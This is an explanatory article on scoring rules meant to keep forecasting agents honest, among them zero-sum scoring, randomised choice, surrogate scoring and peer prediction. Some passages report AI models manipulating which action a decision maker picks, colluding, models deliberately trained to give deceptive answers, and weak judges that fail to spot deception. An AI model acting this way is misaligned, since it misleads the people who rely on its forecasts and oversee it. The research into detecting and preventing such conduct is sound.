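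The decision maker also needs a rule for when agents disagree. Under Hudson's optimistic rule, she considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. If she used the least favourable forecast instead, one agent could block a good action by predicting disaster, and nobody would test the prediction.

The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example, with two agents, A and B, who are both honest about action 2.

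| Forecasts for action 1 (A, B) | Action taken | Independent scores (A, B) | Zero-sum scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.693, −0.693 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | −0.693, −0.916 | 0.223, −0.223 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 2 | −0.562, −0.562 | 0, 0 |

With independent scores, the two agents can settle on the last row. Both prefer it to honesty, and an agent that switched to an honest report would lose 0.131. With zero-sum scores, an agent that made the same switch would gain 0.223, so the lie is unstable.

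Hudson's main theorem covers any number of actions and outcomes, and two or more agents who all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth. The proof has three steps:

1. *In equilibrium, every agent expects a score of exactly 0.* An agent that reports the truth about every action never expects less than the others' average, so each agent can secure at least 0. The scores add up to zero, so no agent can expect more.
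2. *No forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is.* Otherwise, the decision maker would take an action that some agent had exaggerated. Another agent could report the truth about that action without changing her choice, because she considers only the most favourable forecast. The truthful agent would then expect more than 0, which contradicts step 1.
3. *No forecast makes the best action look worse than it is.* Otherwise, another agent could report the truth about it. The decision maker would take it, because step 2 rules out anything that looks better, and the truthful agent would again expect more than 0.

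The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the actions the decision maker rejects. Agents have no reason to lie about these actions, but no strict reason to be honest either. A very large lie is still risky. Suppose B forecasts 0.01 for action 2 instead of 0.25. A can then forecast slightly more than 0.5 for action 2, which makes the decision maker take it, and A scores better than B. In this example, a forecast for action 2 is possible in equilibrium only if it is between about 0.08 and 0.5.

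Hudson also proves a converse, that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this result whatever the decision maker's preferences only if it has the zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other agents' forecasts. Lambert and colleagues also found that the relative score was the only solution, but they did so by requiring payments to balance. In Hudson's setting, the relative score is needed because subtracting the score of an equally good forecast removes any reward for choosing a predictable action.

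The decision maker must describe the actions precisely. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, an agent can still influence which meal the diner orders there. More precise descriptions mean more actions to compare, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and compare the halves, so 1,000 actions require about ten comparisons.

### Experiments in a toy environment

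Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks. Each problem had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and chose actions at random, favoring those that looked better.

Hudson created the incentive to manipulate by letting the training procedure account for how each forecast affected the decision maker's choice. One model trained on its own logarithmic score. A second trained against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. A third trained on two slightly different forecasts of its own, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

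The model without a zero-sum score became the most accurate on the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum methods, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training it against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence on the choice from the training signal. The formula predicts this because the two scores always cancel, so the model can't gain by steering the choice, and training only improves its forecast for the action taken. Using two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the influence did. Hudson suggests that small differences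 between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action chosen.

The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or compared more than two agents. They show that the mechanism can work in training, but they don't test the most important claim about it, because the simulated decision maker did not always take the action that looked best. The competing forecasts also came from the same model, so one agent never had much more information than the other.

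### Where the argument can fail

The theorem assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities. If one agent knows more than another, it can gain by steering the decision maker towards actions where its advantage is largest. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of two developers. Existing forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who is paid for improving these forecasts believes that A's chance is 70% and agrees with the forecast for B. The expert can earn something only if the manager hires A, so it falsely reports that B's chance is below 70%.

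The optimistic rule blocks some lies of this kind but not all. In the example with two actions whose true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, B might mistakenly report 0.4 and 0.45. If A is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and A's expected score is 0.020. If A instead reports 0.4 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2 because of B's mistake, and A's expected score rises to 0.086.

Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but the theorem also assumes that each copy treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy expects its twin's report to match its own, it expects a score of 0 whatever it reports, so the score gives it no incentive to be honest. Another problem arises when agents have different private information. The decision maker's choice of action then reveals something about the other agents' forecasts, so an agent may want to report what it would believe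 after learning of her choice. Hudson names differences in information as the main theoretical gap.

*No collusion.* Under zero-sum scoring, a coalition of all the agents cannot raise its total score, but it can still control the decision. In the table above, two agents who both lie about action 1 receive 0, the same as two honest agents. If they prefer action 2 for some other reason, they can lie without lowering their scores, as long as each trusts the other not to report honestly.

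Cooperation can also help the decision maker. Suppose she averages the forecasts of three agents. Action 1 has a true probability of 0.8, but all three report 0 for it and honestly report 0.6 for action 2. If one agent switches to 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, the averages are 0.33 and 0.40, so she still takes action 2 and no agent can expose the lie alone. Two agents acting together could expose it and score at the third agent's expense. With only two agents, one is enough, and Hudson proves that averaging then works for a decision maker who maximises expected utility. For larger groups, Hudson also proposes, in the 2024 version of the paper, leaving each agent out of the average with a small probability.

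*Equilibrium play.* The theorem describes what happens once no agent can gain by changing its report, but not how agents get there. Until then, the optimistic rule can be hard to follow, because if one agent predicts a 1% chance of disaster and another predicts 40%, the decision maker has to act on the 1%. Honest errors also tend to make the forecast she uses too high, because she picks the highest of many. With eight equally good actions, two agents and independent errors of about 0.05, the highest of the sixteen forecasts is on average about 0.09 too high. This matters little when the actions are equally good, but it would matter if she also had to decide whether to act at all.

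Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable for everyone, but an agent can still gain by surprising a rival. Suppose A and B would both forecast 0.5, but A can secretly cause the event. A reports 0.9, causes the event and beats B by ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59. As with any relative score, A also gains by corrupting B's data or withholding evidence. Hudson's method therefore suits agents that can only submit sealed forecasts, and is a poor choice for agents that share a computer or can act in the world.

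### Choosing actions at random

The decision maker can avoid a contest altogether if she is willing to take every action with some known probability. Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the score by the probability dₐ of the action that she took:

Score = s(forecast for a)/dₐ

An agent receives this score with probability dₐ, so the two factors cancel. Its expected score is the sum of s over all actions, however likely the decision maker is to take each one. In the two-action example, an honest agent expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, while one that reports 0.2 for action 1 expects −1.478. The agent can no longer gain by influencing the decision. Each agent's expected score depends only on its own forecasts, so no agent gains from a rival's failure, and the agents don't need equal knowledge.

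Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can give strict incentives for honesty about every action only if the decision maker takes each action with positive probability. The less likely an action is, the larger in magnitude the score when she takes it. At a probability of 0.001, a logarithmic score of −1.4 becomes −1,400. If the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the decision maker might have to pay.

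A limited budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. Suppose she might owe up to 1 point before the division and can pay at most 20. Each action then needs a probability of at least 5%, so with eight actions, the best can have a probability of at most 65%. That may be acceptable when the actions are prompts or page layouts, but not when one of them could kill a patient. Chen, Kash and colleagues also doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer just because a random draw picked that developer. Agents who share this doubt can safely lie about the slower developer.

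Combining random choice with zero-sum scores reduces this drawback. Hudson shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the decision maker then needs to randomise only among actions she finds acceptable. She gets honest forecasts for all of them and never has to take a terrible action. However, zero-sum scores bring back competition between the agents and the assumption that they have equal knowledge.

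### Paying in proportion to the result

The decision maker can also give the agent a stake in how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving an adviser shares in a firm. An adviser who owns shares wants to recommend the action with the highest expected value, whether or not its outcome is easy to predict.

If the decision maker offers shares at rising prices, the purchase also reveals how much the adviser expects the project to be worth. Let y be her utility from the outcome, here 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and let r be the utility that the adviser predicts. She could pay

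Score = 2·r·y − r²

An adviser that honestly reports an expected utility of p then expects a score of p². In the two-action example, the expected score is 0.25 for recommending action 1 and 0.0625 for recommending action 2. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result does not apply because this rule is not symmetric, since it gives higher scores for good outcomes than for bad ones.

The drawback is that the decision maker learns little else about the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can give strict incentives only for honesty about the best action, its expected utility and any evidence that she will observe herself. If she also rewards accuracy about the rest of the forecast, the adviser again has a reason to recommend actions with predictable outcomes. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same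 poor outcome. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Brier score, an honest adviser scores 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

If she has several advisers, she must also prevent them from short-selling, which would let an adviser profit when the project does badly. Advisers who all own shares have a common interest, much as they would under a shared score.

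This method requires the decision maker to measure how good the outcome was, which is easy for profit but not for a patient's quality of life. Hudson adds that an outcome might change what she wants or her ability to report it, so an agent could gain by influencing her judgement. However, she has to rate only the outcome that happens, whereas Hudson's method requires her to compare whole probability distributions, which can be harder.

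If she wants both a good recommendation and a full forecast, she can ask a different agent for each. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the result. After she commits to that action, the second forecasts its outcome and receives an independent proper score. Neither agent gains from the other's failure, and they don't need equal knowledge. When she can measure the result, this is probably better than a zero-sum contest.

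### AI debate

AI debate is another deliberately zero-sum design. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, picks a winner. Each model has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the judge may correctly decide a question they could not have answered alone. Unlike Hudson's method, debate uses the judge's opinion in place of the ground truth, so a debater can win by being persuasive but wrong. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The Hunger Game Debate suggests that a zero-sum contest can make models less factual, while the untrained reviewers in PROVE, who were not opponents, often approved each other's work unchecked, which a debate is meant to prevent. Neither study trained models to debate, so both are only indirect evidence about whether such training would favour true answers.

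## When the true answer is noisy or missing

An independent score compares an agent's report with a ground truth that no agent controls, but many experiments lack such a truth. People who label answers make mistakes, a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was, and some questions have no answer that anyone can check. The less the experimenter knows about the truth, the more she has to rely on the agents' own reports, which makes their scores depend on each other again.

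### Labels with known error rates

Suppose the experimenter never learns whether an event happened and has only a label z from someone who is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. If she treats the label as the truth in the quadratic score, the agents will forecast the label instead of the event. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects a "yes" label with probability 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66, so it reports 0.66. One-sided errors can distort reports more. If the labeller misses 30% of the events that happen but never labels a non-event "yes", the same agent reports 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49.

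Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this bias by changing the score. Write e₁ for the chance that the label says "no" when the event happened, and e₀ for the chance that it says "yes" when the event didn't happen. For any strictly proper rule S, the corrected score R is

R(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀) · S(r, 1) − e₁ · S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁) · S(r, 0) − e₀ · S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

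A report of 0.7 has a true quadratic score of 0.91 if the event happened and 0.51 if it didn't. With 10% errors each way, the corrected scores are

"Yes" label: (0.9 · 0.91 − 0.1 · 0.51) / 0.8 = 0.96

"No" label: (0.9 · 0.51 − 0.1 · 0.91) / 0.8 = 0.46

If the event happened, the agent gets 0.96 nine times out of ten and 0.46 otherwise, which averages 0.91. If it didn't happen, the average is 0.1 · 0.96 + 0.9 · 0.46 = 0.51. Both averages match the true scores, and the same holds for every other report. Agents therefore still maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, and the experimenter can still compare their accuracy. If the labels come from outside the experiment, no agent gains from another's failure.

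Corrected scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a report of 1 earns 1.125 after a "yes" label and −0.125 after a "no" label. Clamping scores to the range would bring the bias back, and an agent with a belief of 0.9 would then do best to report 0.75. If the experimenter needs scores between 0 and 1, she can add 0.125 to each one and divide by 1.25, which leaves the best report unchanged.

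The correction also makes scores noisier. For a report of 0.7, the gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.40 to 0.50 with 10% errors, and to 2.00 with 40% errors. If half the labels say "yes", an experimenter needs 16 times as many questions at 40% as at 10% to measure an agent's average score with the same precision. When e₁ + e₀ = 1, the label has no connection with the truth, and the formula divides by zero. The formula works again when the sum is greater than 1, because a label that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is right equally often.

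With more than two outcomes, the experimenter needs to know how likely each label is for each true outcome. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the label is right half the time and is each of the two wrong outcomes a quarter of the time. The corrected score is then three times the score for the labelled outcome, minus the scores for the other two.

The proof requires that, given the true answer, the label's errors are independent of what the agent knows. An agent that has read the same misleading article as the labeller can predict some of the labeller's mistakes, and it can raise its score by forecasting them. This is a danger when the agents and the labeller are copies of one AI model.

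### Noise in the outcome itself

Even when the label is correct, the better forecaster can get the worse score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, agent A reports 0.7 and agent B reports 0.9. B scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over ten such questions, B beats A 15% of the time and ties 23% of the time.

An experimenter who has an estimate of the probability can score reports against the estimate instead of the outcome. The estimate can be wrong in any one case, as long as it is right on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, and the score is 1 − (estimate − report)². A report of 0.7 then scores 0.99, while a report of 0.8 scores 0.98 on average. Witkowski and co-authors proposed these proxy scoring rules in 2017. If the experimenter has no outside estimate, they suggest taking the agents'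 average report and moving it away from 0.5, so that 0.7 becomes 0.84.

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", presents a related method for contests. To score a forecaster on one question, the method finds which of the other forecasters were most accurate on the other questions and averages their forecasts for this one. The forecaster's score is their forecast's squared distance from that average. Outcomes are used only to decide whose forecasts to average. In the example above, any average below 0.8, such as 0.75, would put A ahead of B.

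Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the best forecaster, meaning the one whose forecasts cluster most tightly around the truth, is more likely to win when the reference is more precise. A contest with a more precise reference therefore needs fewer questions to find the best forecaster. The proof assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction, that the questions are independent and alike, and that forecasters' errors on a question are independent of each other.

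They tested this on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They scored everyone on random sets of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well these scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted it better than ordinary squared errors. The same was true for 304 forecasters in a competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The most accurate reference for the blog contest was the average forecast of roughly the top 5% of participants, though the exact percentage made little difference.

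The evidence on incentives is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a winner-takes-all contest can have an honest equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which suggests that noise in the outcomes causes much of the distortion. They don't prove that WOMAC is truthful, and acknowledge that historical data can't show this.

One reason for doubt is that a forecaster can score higher by ignoring evidence its peers lack. Suppose A has evidence that raises its belief from 0.3 to 0.9, and knows that the top forecasters haven't seen it. The reference will be about 0.3, so A earns 0.64 for honestly reporting 0.9 and 1.00 for reporting 0.3. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that choosing peers by their accuracy keeps the contest from becoming a game of guessing what others will say. Their method protects a forecaster from weak peers, but it can still reward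 a dishonest report when good peers all lack the same evidence.

The other problem is that A's report can be part of B's reference. In a contest with 1,683 people, the top 5% is 84 people, so one forecaster can hardly move the average. With three agents, A's report could be B's entire reference, and A could misreport to make B look inaccurate. So WOMAC is better suited to large contests than to small experiments.

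### Scoring agents against each other

Sometimes there is no outcome to score reports against, for example when agents rate the quality of a product or an essay. Rewarding agents for agreeing with each other can then lead them to report falsely, as *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows with an example. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably of low quality, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If buyers are rewarded for agreeing, this buyer does best to say "good".

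Their solution, called peer prediction, treats each rating as a forecast of another buyer's rating. "Bad" becomes a forecast of 0.54 that the other buyer will say "good", and "good" becomes a forecast of 0.71. The experimenter then scores the forecast with a proper rule. Under the logarithmic score, a buyer with a bad experience expects

Saying "bad": 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 = −0.69

Saying "good": 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 = −0.75

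This buyer does best by answering honestly, because "bad" implies the forecast that the buyer actually believes. The experimenter must know the probabilities in the example to work out the forecasts, but the buyers only need to give their ratings.

The calculation assumes that the other buyer is honest, but under this rule an agent's best answer depends on what the others say. If the other buyer says "good" regardless of experience, saying "good" scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 and saying "bad" scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Everyone saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, although the ratings contain no information. Buyers even score higher in this equilibrium, since they average −0.63 when they are all honest.

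Peer prediction can also bring back a conflict of interest if the agents have to fund each other's rewards. An earlier version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balances the budget by charging each buyer's reward to someone whose rating the buyer isn't predicting. That person can't reduce the charge by changing their own rating, but still gains if the buyer predicts badly.

Later work tried to make honesty more attractive than empty agreement. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Other mechanisms give the honest equilibrium the highest payoff. But Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) point out in the conference version of their paper that these mechanisms leave at least one other equilibrium with the same payoff.

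### Working out the error rates from agreement

Liu and colleagues get around this problem by asking many similar questions. At least three agents answer each one. To score agent A on a question, the experimenter picks another agent at random and turns that agent's report into a label, so that a report of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7. She works out the label's error rates from how often the other agents agree, then applies the correction for noisy labels.

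Write s for the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", u for the chance of a "yes" label on those questions, and v for the chance of a "yes" label on the rest. Suppose that, over many questions, one label says "yes" 60% of the time, two labels from different agents both say "yes" 42% of the time, and three all say "yes" 31.8% of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, then

s · u + (1 − s) · v = 0.60

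s · u² + (1 − s) · v² = 0.42

s · u³ + (1 − s) · v³ = 0.318

These equations give u + v = 1.1 and u · v = 0.24, so one chance is 0.8 and the other is 0.3. Either s = 0.6, with u = 0.8 and v = 0.3, or s = 0.4, with the values swapped. In the second case, the agents usually report the opposite of the truth. More data cannot distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same reports, so the experimenter has to know whether most of the true answers are "yes". If they are, the error rates are e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.3, and a report of 0.7 scores 1.07 or 0.27, depending on the label.

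With enough questions and agents, Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, under four assumptions:

- The questions are independent and alike, such as whether each study in one journal will replicate.
- The agents' information on each question is independent, given the true answer.
- The share of "yes" answers is not exactly one half, and the experimenter knows which side of one half it is on.
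- Each agent uses the same strategy on every question.

Agents no longer gain by agreeing regardless of the truth. If everyone always says "yes", the labels are unrelated to the truth, and the agents score 0. As long as the other agents' reports contain some information, A's expected score is the same as if it were scored against the truth. If B performs worse, A's score gets noisier but its average doesn't change, so the mechanism comes close to scoring each agent independently without using ground truth.

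The second and fourth assumptions are the most likely to fail. If the agents agreed to say "yes" whenever a question had an even number of words, their answers would match perfectly, and the equations would imply that they were perfectly informed. Liu and colleagues accept that no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without ground truth if agents can coordinate through side information of this kind. Agents that run on the same language model may coordinate without any agreement, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

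Liu and colleagues tested the mechanism on 14 sets of human forecasts for which they knew the answers. For each of three scoring rules, the correlation between the surrogate scores and the true scores exceeded 0.8 in nine sets. The surrogate scores understated forecasters' errors by about 20%, perhaps because people share some of their mistakes. The surrogate scores were less reliable for identifying individual top forecasters. Only 40% of the forecasters they ranked in the top 10% were also in the top 10% by Brier score. The correlations fell when each question had only four or five forecasts.

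### A judge in place of the truth

Experimenters working with language models often ask a person or another model to judge the answers. If the judge assesses each answer separately, one agent's score doesn't affect another's, but the agents are rewarded for convincing the judge. An agent that thinks its answer has a 30% chance of being right and a 90% chance of satisfying the judge does best to report a confidence of 0.9. If it can choose between answers, it does best to give the one the judge is most likely to accept.

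The correction for noisy labels doesn't solve this, because a judge's error rates depend on what the agents do. A judge might accept 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but training rewards agents for the wrong answers the judge accepts, so they will produce more of those. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that model judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size.

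Qiu and colleagues propose a version of peer prediction. A small model, the "expert", estimates the probability of agent B's answer before and after seeing agent A's answer. A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert doesn't decide who is right, so it can be much weaker than the agents, and using a weaker expert helped. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on A's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more, while an expert that can solve the question alone learns little from A.

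In the main training experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. Using an expert with only 135 million parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy, while using a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

The method does not always outperform a judge. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with the correctness of individual answers, for agents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

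| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A judge about as capable as the agents was therefore the better choice, and peer prediction was useful only when no such judge was available. The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

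Peer prediction is also open to collusion. In a test with four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest agents still scored better when two agents were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but this covers only an agent that deceives alone, not a group that deceives together.

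An experimenter who can check some of the answers may not need any of these methods. After the agents have reported, she can choose a tenth of the questions at random, find their true answers, and give ten times the usual score on those questions and zero on the rest. As with actions chosen at random, the larger score offsets the smaller chance that a question is scored, so each agent's expected score stays the same.
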